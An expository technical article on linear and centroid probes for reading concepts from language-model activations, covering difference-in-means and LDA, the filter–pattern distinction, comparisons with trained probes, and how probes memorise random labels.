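# Centroid probes and rotated-label controls: what a linear readout of a language model shows

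## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a neural network, often a large language model, computes while processing that text. The property could be the tense of a sentence or the nationality of a person it mentions. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds at a given point in its computation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks them among the most widely used tools for doing so. A probe's score is easy to get but harder to interpret, because quite different situations can produce the same score.

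The name "linear probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image classifiers, and compared these linear classifiers to thermometers placed throughout the network, which measure it without changing it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two papers from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

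### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each token in the text, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and its layers then revise these lists one after another. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, while the 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers and lists of 16,384. Several thousand numbers per list is typical, and the seven open models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) have lists of 1,600 to 5,376.

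Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. If hₗ is the residual stream at one position after layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling,

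hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output.

An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one position. A twelve-token question produces 384 activations in a 32-layer model. An activation's individual coordinates need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole activation space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So there is no particular reason to expect a "citizenship" number at coordinate 2,031. Information can lie along any direction, so a probe weighs all the coordinates together.

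### One probe from start to finish

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models questions such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" (Argentina). Questions of this type are common in the field, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) also has a person–country task. We can use them to test whether a probe can read the person's country from the activation at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer.

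Before the first layer, a linear probe at the last position can't identify who the question is about, because the activation there is the embedding of the last token, which is the same for every person. In later layers, attention has carried any information about Ponce to the last position from earlier ones.

Suppose a researcher has a list of 1,200 people, 50 from each of 24 countries. She runs one question about each person through the 8-billion-parameter Llama, saves the 4,096 numbers at the last position after layer 20, and labels them with a country. The model's weights stay fixed. The label could be the person's true country or the country the model names, and these differ whenever the model is wrong. Rana uses the model's answer, even when it is wrong. A probe for the truth and a probe for the model's answer measure different things, so a report of a probe's accuracy should specify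 which labels the probe used.

Next, Rana puts half the people in a training set and half in a test set. She has to split the data by person (more generally by item, the thing an example is about) because questions about the same item are near copies of each other. If she had asked about Ponce in three wordings, all three would have to go in the same set.

The probe has one weight vector wₖ and one constant bₖ for each country k. For an activation h it computes

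scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

and predicts the country with the highest score. Training turns the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights so that the labelled countries become as probable as possible. This is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. (A centroid probe skips this fitting and picks the class whose average activation is nearest.) For 24 countries and 4,096 coordinates the probe has 98,328 adjustable numbers, and the researcher has 600 training examples to fit them to. That imbalance causes a good deal of trouble.

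The result is the held-out accuracy, the share of the 600 test people whose country the probe gets right. Guessing among 24 equally common countries gives about 4%, and a guessing probe will usually score between about 2.5% and 6% on a test set of this size. If the countries were not equally common, the baseline would be higher. If Americans made up 30% of the list, for example, a probe could score 30% by always predicting the United States, without using the model's activations.

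Chance is the lowest sensible baseline for a probe's score, and it is often too low. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers have compared such scores with those from always guessing the most frequent label, from probes on simpler inputs such as fixed word vectors, and from probes on a model with random weights. Probes on random networks do surprisingly well. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

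Finally, Rana repeats the procedure at every layer, which gives her 32 probes and a curve of accuracy against depth. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) contrasts such sweeps, which take more compute but are specific to the property in question, with the rule of thumb that middle layers are richest in information. The best of 32 noisy scores is too high on average, so the test set should not be used to choose the layer. She picks the layer of interest using only training questions.

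A linear probe measures how accessible information is to a linear readout, so a curve that rises from layer to layer means that the information is becoming more accessible. This can happen even while the total amount of information falls. By the data processing inequality, a layer taken over all positions together cannot contain more information about the prompt than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between amount and accessibility with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture.

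Researchers prefer simple probes because a complex probe can work out a property that the model itself hasn't. John Hewitt observes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on his 2019 work with Percy Liang, that if an activation preserves the whole sentence, a complex enough probe can find in it anything one could find in the sentence itself.

Because a linear probe is simple, a low score is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and describes cases where a nonlinear probe recovers sentence structure better than linear ones do. The score also depends on how the concept is labelled. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a stone is black or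 white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the same stones were labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. A claim that a concept is decodable therefore needs to specify the probe and the baseline it beat, and to rest on examples that the probe did not see in training.

### Three explanations of a high score

If the probe at layer 20 gets 80% of the test questions right, most researchers hope it is because the activation carries the concept. In that case, the model has retrieved the fact that Ponce was Argentine, and this has pushed the activation in a direction shared by questions about Argentines, whatever their names or professions. A probe that learned the direction from questions about other Argentines would then work for Ponce too.

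Alternatively, the probe may have memorised its items. The activation very likely contains traces of who the question is about, and with nearly a hundred thousand adjustable numbers the probe can learn to recognise individual people and attach a country to each. The link between Ponce and Argentina would then come from the researcher's labels, and the model might contain no information about it. Hewitt asks in a post, "did my probe just learn the task itself?" The post also compares probes to craftspeople rather than to a thermometer, because their results depend on their skill as well as on their materials.

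Memorising raises test accuracy only if the same people appear in both the training and test sets. This happens when a careless split puts one wording of the Ponce question in training and another in the test. Splitting by item prevents this but doesn't show how much the probe can memorise. Researchers measure that with random-label controls, and call the gap between accuracy on real and on random labels selectivity. Large networks had just been found to fit completely random labels, and Alain and Bengio warned at the outset that readings from a probe that did the same would be meaningless.

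The remaining possibility is that the probe detects something correlated with the concept. The most obvious candidate is the person's name. A Japanese-sounding name is strong evidence that someone is a Japanese citizen, and "Aníbal Ponce" at least narrows the options to countries where people have Spanish names. The activation may well encode the language of the name and nothing about citizenship. Splitting the data by item doesn't rule this out, because the Japanese people in the test set have Japanese names too. A better check is to test the probe on people whose names suggest the wrong country, such as Argentines with Italian surnames.

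Every kind of label has its own version of this problem. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting which word is present, and Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. The 80% could also come partly from recalled facts and partly from the sound of names, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

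### Decodable and used

Even if the activation encodes the person's country and the probe reads exactly that, the model may not use it. The researcher trained the probe after the model was finished, and nothing ties the probe's weights to how the model works. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method and notes that early researchers largely assumed the link existed. Some thought that a linear probe, because it is so simple, would reveal features the network actually uses.

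A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an activation can contain a lot of information that no later layer reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that models can encode properties, such as the tense of a verb, that don't help with the task they were trained on. Careful papers now limit their claims accordingly. For example, *Model Internals Speak Volumes* treats probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claims.

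Lee and colleagues think that much of the literature still fails to distinguish the two claims, and they propose a definition to separate them. Any claim about a linear representation must specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and constants b keep the average prediction error over those inputs below a chosen tolerance. They call this representation formation. In the running example, the feature could be the country of citizenship, the model the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the location the last position after layer 20, the inputs questions about people from 24 countries, and the tolerance 20% errors. Representation use also requires that altering the activation at that location produce the corresponding change in the model's output.

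The definition is a clear improvement on talk of concepts being "in" a model, but its condition for formation is weaker than it looks, because a correlate of the feature can satisfy it. If names and citizenship go together in the chosen inputs, weights that respond only to names may stay within the tolerance, and citizenship then counts as linearly represented. If the inputs cover only a few hundred people, weights that act as a lookup table may also pass. A claim that holds for one list of people can therefore fail for another in which names are a poor guide to citizenship.

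Testing whether the model uses the information the probe reads out requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation and observes what the model does. For example, she could change the activation at the end of the Ponce question until the probe outputs "Chile", run the remaining layers, and check whether the model answers "Chile".

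## How a centroid probe is built and what it can miss

A researcher who wants to change an activation until a probe outputs "Chile" needs to know roughly where the activations for Chile lie. The simplest estimate is their average, or centroid, and a centroid probe uses only centroids. Rana used such centroids for the answers of four models.

In the running example, the training set has 25 people from each country. For Chile, the researcher averages the 25 activations at the end of the questions about Chileans, which gives Chile's centroid, a list of 4,096 numbers. She does the same for the other 23 countries. To classify a test question, she measures the distance from its activation to each of the 24 centroids and picks the country with the closest one. The method has no optimisation step and no settings to tune, so two researchers with the same training data will build the same probe.

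### Nearest average as a linear rule

A rule about distances doesn't look linear, because distances involve squares. The squares turn out not to matter. If μₖ is the centroid of class k and h is the new activation, the squared distance between them is

|h − μₖ|² = |h|² − 2 μₖ · h + |μₖ|²

The term |h|² is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class is nearest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 leaves a score that is highest for the nearest centroid:

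scoreₖ = μₖ · h − |μₖ|²/2

A centroid probe is a linear probe whose weight vector for class k is the class centroid μₖ and whose constant is −|μₖ|²/2. It has as many parameters as a trained linear probe, but the class averages determine all of them.

Here is the calculation for activations with only two coordinates, three countries, two training examples per country and a new activation h = (3, 3):

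| Country | Training activations | Centroid | Constant | Score of h | Squared distance to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | (3, 1), (5, 3) | (4, 2) | −10 | 12 + 6 − 10 = 8 | 2 |
| Japan | (0, 4), (2, 6) | (1, 5) | −13 | 3 + 15 − 13 = 5 | 8 |
| Chile | (4, −2), (6, 0) | (5, −1) | −13 | 15 − 3 − 13 = −1 | 20 |

Argentina has both the highest score and the shortest distance. Without the constants, Argentina and Japan would tie at 18, because a plain dot product favours classes with long centroids.

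With only two classes, the probe needs just the difference between the two scores, which simplifies to

score₁ − score₀ = (μ₁ − μ₀) · (h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)

The probe projects the activation onto a single direction, the difference between the two class centroids. Its boundary crosses the line between the centroids at the midpoint and at a right angle. For Argentina against Japan, the direction is (3, −3) and the midpoint is (2.5, 3.5). Papers on language models call this a difference-in-means or mass-mean probe.

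### Cosine distance, centring and whitening

A common variant compares angles instead of distances. It scales each centroid to length one and picks the class whose centroid has the largest dot product with the activation, which is also the class with the largest cosine. This rule is also linear, with weights μₖ/|μₖ| and no constant. The two rules can pick different classes. For example, the activation (1, 1.5) is closer to Argentina's centroid than to Japan's (squared distances of 9.25 and 12.25), but it has a higher cosine with Japan's centroid (0.92 versus 0.87).

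Angles depend on where the origin is. If all activations share a large common component, all the centroids point in nearly the same direction and the cosines hardly differ. Researchers therefore often subtract the overall average activation first, which is called mean-centring. This can change the result of the cosine rule but not the distance rule, because moving every point by the same amount leaves distances unchanged. With Argentina and Japan alone, centring moves the origin to the midpoint between their centroids. The two centroids then have equal length, and both rules assign (1, 1.5) to Argentina.

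Whitening is a bigger change. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a difference of 2 means little in a direction where members of the same class routinely differ by 10. The researcher estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around their own class's centroid, and multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2). The variation within classes is then equally large in every direction. The nearest centroid after whitening is the one that minimises

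(h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

and the same expansion as before gives weights Σ⁻¹μₖ and constant −μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ/2. For equally common classes this is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, describe the relationship from the other side. For them, difference-in-means is LDA with the simplifying assumption that Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

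Whitening needs a lot of data. For 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With 600 training examples and 24 class averages to subtract, the estimated matrix has nonzero variance in at most 576 directions, so it has no inverse. The researcher has to discard the remaining directions or add a small constant variance to every direction, and the probe's accuracy can depend on that choice.

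Each of these rules is the best possible one under some conditions. Suppose the classes are equally common, the centroids are known exactly, and the activations of each class form a Gaussian cloud. If the clouds are round and of equal size, no rule makes fewer errors than the nearest-centroid rule. If the centroids also have equal lengths, the cosine rule is equivalent to it. If all the clouds are stretched in the same way, whitening makes them round, so LDA is best. If the clouds differ in shape, the best boundary is generally curved, and all these rules make more errors than it would.

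*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, finds the same direction as LDA when the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data is unlimited. In that setting, a trained probe can do no better than a whitened centroid probe.

### Weights and class patterns

It is risky to call a trained probe's direction the model's truth direction, even if it separates true from false statements. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this kind of risk for probes on brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

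In their first example, one measurement channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1, which puts half of the weight on a channel that contains no signal.

In their second example the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first coordinate. Within each class, however, the two coordinates are negatively correlated, with covariance matrix

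Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

LDA gives weights proportional to (1, 2). The larger weight goes to the coordinate that carries no information about the class, because it helps predict and remove the noise in the first coordinate. The difference in means, (3, 0), correctly shows where the classes differ, but with these numbers the plain centroid rule classifies only about 93% of new examples correctly, compared with 99% for LDA.

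Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Probe weights are a filter, and the difference in means is a pattern. Multiplying a linear filter by the covariance matrix converts it into a pattern. In the example, Σ times (1, 2) is (0.42, 0), which again points along the difference in means. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, on the grounds that raw weights can fall on sources that serve only to cancel correlated noise.

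Marks and Tegmark describe the same problem in language models. Suppose truth has a direction in activation space, and an unrelated feature has another direction that isn't at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The difference in means doesn't tilt, because the unrelated feature averages out within each class. *StefanHex's Shortform* concludes that the tilted direction is better for classifying and the untilted one is better for steering the model.

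Other features average out only if they are unrelated to the label. The features of Japanese names, for example, don't average out among Japanese citizens, so the Japanese centroid includes them.

### Centroid probes against trained probes

Marks and Tegmark tested the approach on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". They trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on others about different topics. Mass-mean probes generalised about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models, but worse in the smallest.

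The differences were greater when they used the directions to change the model's activations. They gave the model a Spanish word with a claimed English translation, added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the claim, and measured how far the model's judgement moved from "false" towards "true". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated false claims as it normally treats true ones. For probes trained on statements about cities, the mass-mean direction moved the 13-billion-parameter model by 0.77, and the logistic regression direction moved it by 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.58 and 0.55.

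These results favour the centroid direction, but the logistic regression directions were tested with smaller pushes. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it changed its own probe's output by the difference between the average false statement and the average true one. For the mass-mean probe, this means adding the whole difference in means. For a tilted direction, a shorter push produces the required change. A mass-mean direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text, with no labels for truth, also moved the 13-billion-parameter model by 0.70, so a strong effect on true/false answers is not enough to identify a direction as truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this effect may arise because true translations are also much more probable as text.

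Mallen and Belrose set a harder test of generalisation in the same year. They fine-tuned three versions each of eight language models to judge sums correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice. When it contained the name Bob, the models were trained to judge sums as if the first digit of every correct answer were one higher. Mallen and Belrose then trained probes on easy sums with Alice and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard sums with Bob, which the model itself answers wrongly.

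They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Difference-in-means reached 0.81, logistic regression 0.74 and LDA 0.73. Whitening hurt here, even though it is the better rule for Gaussian data, probably because the noise LDA learned to cancel on Alice's easy sums was different on Bob's hard ones. Marks and Tegmark had anticipated this and used the covariance correction only when the test and training statements came from the same dataset.

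More recent evidence supports this. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe on medical questions in several styles of writing. They perform almost equally in every style except "note", where difference-in-means is better in all four models, by 0.07 AUC on average. When the probes read the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question, the gap in that style grows to 0.118.

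In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many labelled examples a centroid probe needs on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their probes read the last token of an answer and predict whether the answer is correct, and no question appears in both training and test data. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the centroid probe's AUC rose from 0.60 with 5 labels to 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. It matched or beat a trained probe at every label count. On Qwen2-7B, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, the two probes' AUCs stayed within 0.005 of each other up to 100 labels. With 400 labels, the centroid probe reached 0.907, compared with 0.894 for the trained probe.

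Cho and colleagues conclude that two centroids are enough, and explain this by saying that a mean takes less data to estimate than a separating boundary. That explanation fits the Qwen2 results poorly. The advantage should be largest when labels are scarce, but the centroid probe did better only with 200 or more labels.

Before averaging, the researchers also projected the activations onto two to eight directions chosen with partial least squares, which uses the labels to find directions along which activations vary with the label. Without this step, difference-in-means reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 across models, and the projection added between 0.03 and 0.08. On GPT-2, the best of these small subspaces gave 0.76, while logistic regression on all coordinates with all the data reached 0.80. Raw class averages thus achieve most of the performance of logistic regression, and some further fitting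 to the labels makes up much of the difference.

The other checks support a simple shift between two averages. Classifiers that also model the shape of each class, including Mahalanobis distance (the distance after whitening) and several nonlinear methods, came within 0.02 AUC of the linear probe. Giving each class two or three centroids instead of one lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, so the classes don't seem to contain several separate clusters.

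The class averages used to build a centroid probe depend on the dataset as much as on the concept. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 AUC on three other question sets, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored below chance, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval probe directions were almost at right angles. Training on several datasets together raised Qwen2-7B's average AUC on the first three question sets from 0.66 to 0.91.

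### Why averages work so well

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, offer an explanation based on high-dimensional geometry for why averages suffice even when the members of a class differ greatly from each other. They tested it on 36 models of images, sound and text. Their probe is the cosine version of the centroid rule, and its accuracy closely tracks that of trained linear classifiers.

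Avidan and colleagues describe each activation as its class's centroid plus a residual. In the image model DINOv3, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, residuals are on average about 1.5 times as long as the centroids. If that variation were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, only about 1/64 of a residual's length would lie along any one direction, or roughly 2% of the centroid's length. Only variation towards another class's centroid can cause an error, and 2% is far too little. They calculate that, with evenly spread variation, errors among 1,000 classes would begin only when residuals were about 20 times as long as the centroids.

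The real probe does make errors, and gets 85.5% of images right. To find out why, Avidan and colleagues rotated the residuals of each class by a random amount around the class's centroid. This left the centroids, the lengths of the residuals and the distances between members of a class unchanged, and altered only the directions in which the class was spread out. Accuracy rose to 100%. So the errors come from variation that points towards particular centroids, and neither the total amount of variation nor the closeness of the centroids explains them. (The rotation requires knowing each image's true class, so it can diagnose errors but can't improve a probe in practice.)

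Only a few directions are troublesome. For an average image class, about 14 of the 999 rivals account for 90% of the cases of strongest competitor. In language models, where the task is to predict which of 320 common words comes next in a children's story, the rivals tend to be related words. In Qwen3-32B, the main rivals of "forest" include "park", "garden" and "grass". Larger Qwen3 models have slightly more spread-out classes, but their variation points less towards the rivals, and they are more accurate, with 57% for the largest against 41% for the smallest.

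A centroid probe can therefore work well even when examples within a class vary a lot, as long as little of that variation points towards other classes. The theory also applies only when the classes have different centroids, but a model can represent a concept whose classes have the same centroid.

### Concepts coded by distance from a centre

If texts that mention a country have the values −0.5 and 0.5 along some direction, and texts that don't have the values −3 and 3, then distance from zero distinguishes the two groups. But both groups average zero, so a centroid probe can't separate them. No other linear probe can either, because it has only one boundary, and the values for texts without a country lie on both sides of the values for texts with one.

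BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, built a small text classifier as a puzzle. The classifier detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or a country. *One axis and two features*, a LessWrong forum post, examines one of its layers, which has 64 coordinates. For seven features, linear probes reach an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", a linear probe scores 0.487 and nearest-centroid classification has an accuracy of 49.5%, both no better than guessing. A small neural network trained on the same activations reaches 0.987, so the activations contain information about "country" that both linear methods miss.

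The post traces the information about whether a text mentions a country to the direction that also codes for food. Texts about food lie on the positive side of this axis and other texts on the negative side. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero, while texts that mention no country lie far from zero on either side. The square of a text's position on the axis alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

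The puzzle's designers chose this arrangement, so it is weak evidence of how often language models encode concepts this way. But training can produce a similar arrangement without a prescribed shape. The post's author trained another classifier to detect all eight features while preventing a linear probe from reading "country" at one layer. The country texts formed two separate clumps with the other texts between them. A linear probe then scored 0.519, and a nonlinear probe scored 0.974.

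Probing neighbouring layers can reveal when a linear probe has missed information. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring*, another write-up of the puzzle, reports linear-probe scores for "country" of 0.99, 0.43 and 0.96 at three successive layers. A researcher who probed only the middle layer would have concluded that the classifier had lost the information there, but the next layer made it linearly readable again.

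### Equal averages and an above-chance score

A centroid probe can also make the opposite error, scoring above chance when the true class averages are identical and the classes differ only in how widely they vary.

Suppose two classes on a line both have mean 0, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other has 2. A boundary at 1, with everything above it assigned to the wider class, gets 84% of the narrow class and 31% of the wide class right, for an average accuracy of 57%. A boundary at 0 would give 50%.

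A centroid probe puts its boundary halfway between the two training averages, neither of which is exactly 0 because of chance. The wider class's average is noisier, so it usually lies further from 0. The boundary then falls on the same side of 0 as that average, and the points beyond it are mainly outlying members of the wide class, as in the example. Less often, the narrow class's average lies further out, and accuracy falls below 50%.

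Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) simulated this case 100,000 times in *The Same Analysis Approach*, with 20 random numbers per dataset and the same two standard deviations. The nearest-centroid classifier got 51% right on average, with 56% for the narrow class and 47% for the wide one. A linear support vector machine, which is a trained classifier, got 55%. The difference in spread therefore affects the centroid classifier too, but less than the trained one.

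This is consistent with a theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite, according to which no linear predictor can beat a constant guess when all class averages are equal. The theorem applies to losses such as cross-entropy, which penalise misplaced confidence. It doesn't cover accuracy, which depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls on.

Even a bias of one percentage point can become statistically significant when it recurs in every participant or every model. Görgen and colleagues give an example from a brain-imaging experiment in which people pressed a button 12 times with the left hand and 3 times with the right in each run. The analysis averaged the presses of each hand and then trained a support vector machine on the averages. An average of 3 measurements has twice the standard deviation of an average of 12, so the averaging created a difference in variance. The analysis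 appeared to find information about the hand all over the brain within two seconds of the press, which is too early for the blood-flow signal that the scanner measures. When the researchers ran the same analysis on 10,000 datasets of random numbers, 33% gave a significant result, instead of the expected 5%. After they equalised the number of presses, the figure was 5.4%.

The same could happen in a language model if a researcher averages activations over all the tokens of a text and one class has longer texts than the other. The researcher can fix this by averaging over the same number of tokens in both classes. Running the whole analysis on random numbers, with the original class sizes and text lengths, will show whether any bias remains. If the variances differ in the model itself, an above-chance score reflects a real difference between the classes, but it is not evidence of two separate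 centroids.

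## How a probe memorises its training examples

The trained country probe from the running example has 98,328 adjustable numbers but was trained on only 600 people. It would fit its training set perfectly even if the researcher had assigned the countries at random. A centroid probe has no weights to tune, but it also memorises, because each training example contributes to the average of its own class.

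### How many labels a linear classifier can fit

Three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, can be labelled black or white in eight ways, and for each of them some straight line separates the black points from the white ones. Four points have 16 labellings, and a line can produce only 14 of them. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem gives the count for any number of points and coordinates. Cover had set out most of the argument in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

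The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions that no four lie on a plane. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding points one at a time. Every labelling of the old points that a linear boundary can produce extends to the new point in at least one way. If some boundary for that labelling passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension. So if C(N, d) is the number of labellings of N points in d dimensions that a linear classifier can produce,

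C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

The share of the 2ᴺ possible labellings that a linear classifier can fit equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

With d + 1 points there are only d tosses, so the probability is 1 and the classifier can fit every labelling. With 2(d + 1) points there are 2d + 1 tosses, so getting at most d heads is as likely as getting at most d tails, and the classifier can fit half of all labellings. For the 4,096 coordinates of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, these limits are 4,097 and 8,194 points. The share of labellings that a linear probe can fit drops sharply around the second limit, from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

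The researcher's 600 people are far below either limit. Having 24 countries instead of two labels doesn't prevent memorisation, because with so few points the probe can fit each country's scores separately and exactly.

A perfect fit also doesn't determine how new points are classified. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training labels can put it in either class. When there are no more training points than coordinates, every new point in general position is ambiguous, whatever the labels. The 600 labels alone therefore can't determine the country of a 601st person. If the probe gets that person right, it is because real classes cluster together and the training method tends to produce some boundaries rather than others, two factors that Cover deliberately left out.

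Real activations may violate the theorem's assumptions, as Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* for data in general. Two well-separated clusters are easy to divide however many points they contain, while a linear classifier can fail on as few as four points in a plane if they aren't in general position. In the extreme case, at the last position before the first layer, all 600 activations are identical, so no probe can give them different labels.

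Correlation between the points matters less on its own. In *Training a perceptron by a bit sequence*, Schröder, Kinzel and Kanter trained a linear classifier on overlapping windows of a random string of bits, so neighbouring examples shared all but one of their bits. With random labels, the classifier could still fit about 1.98 examples per weight, against a theoretical limit of 2. This figure fell to about 1.7 only when the label was the bit that followed the window in the string.

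### Why averages memorise too

For a centroid probe, suppose the researcher draws N random points with d coordinates, each coordinate having mean 0 and variance 1. She then gives half of the points the label y = 1 and half the label y = −1, at random. The probe's direction is the difference between the two class averages, which she can write as a single sum:

w = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2/N)(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N)

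The midpoint between the centroids is close enough to zero here to ignore, so the probe classifies the training point xⱼ correctly if yⱼ(w · xⱼ) is positive. This quantity is the sum of two parts. The first, (2/N)|xⱼ|², comes from the point's own contribution to its centroid. It is always positive and is about 2d/N. The second comes from the dot products of xⱼ with the other N − 1 points, and these products have random signs.

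In 4,096 dimensions, a point's product with itself is about 4,096, while its product with another random point is typically only about 64 in either direction. With 400 points, the products with the others add up to about 64 × √400 = 1,280, again in either direction. The point's own contribution is therefore 3.2 times as large as the typical noise. In general the ratio is √(d/N), and since the noise is approximately normal,

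training accuracy ≈ Φ(√(d/N))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For d = 4,096 and N = 400 this gives about 99.9%. A new point has made no contribution to either centroid, so only the noise is left and held-out accuracy is 50%.

Physicists know this calculation from models of memory. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, derive it for Hebb's rule, an early model of learning in the brain. The rule adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. When the two classes are the same size, the resulting weights are proportional to the difference between the class averages. Schröder and colleagues obtain the same signal and noise for random labels.

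High training accuracy doesn't rule out that the probe has also found something real. Horner and Kühn give the held-out error of Hebb's rule for labels that do follow a linear rule, when the inputs are random and vary equally in all directions:

error = (1/π) arctan √(πd/2N)

With 400 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the probe would get about 58% of new points right. Its training accuracy would be at least 99.9% whether the labels followed the real rule or came from coin tosses, so only its accuracy on new points distinguishes the two cases.

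More classes make memorising easier because each centroid then averages fewer examples. Each of the researcher's 24 centroids averages 25 people, so each person contributes 4% of their own country's centroid. If variance were evenly spread, a person's own centroid would outscore any other given centroid by about nine standard deviations. The probe would then perfectly reproduce a random assignment of countries to people.

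### Uneven variance and effective dimension

The calculation so far assumes that activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, and real activations don't. If Σ is their covariance matrix, a centred activation's product with itself is on average tr Σ, the sum of the variances along all directions. Its product with another activation has variance tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared variances. Putting these into the same argument replaces d by

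d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

This number is called the effective dimension or participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that it equals d when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when all the variance lies along one direction. A few large variances reduce it sharply. If one direction out of 4,096 has 100 times the variance of each of the others, the effective dimension is about 1,250. If it has 1,000 times the variance, the effective dimension is about 26.

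With an effective dimension of 50 and 400 examples, the centroid probe's training accuracy on random labels falls from 99.9% to about 64%. The formula is only a rough guide when a few directions dominate, because the noise then differs a lot between examples. In the 24-country case, the probe would still classify about a third of the people in its training set correctly when their countries are assigned at random, compared with 4% by guessing.

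Measured effective dimensions vary widely. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with 768 coordinates and found an effective dimension of roughly ten in the middle layers and seventy or more at the last layer. With 400 examples, these dimensions correspond to training accuracies on random labels of about 56% and 66% respectively, compared with 92% if all 768 coordinates varied equally.

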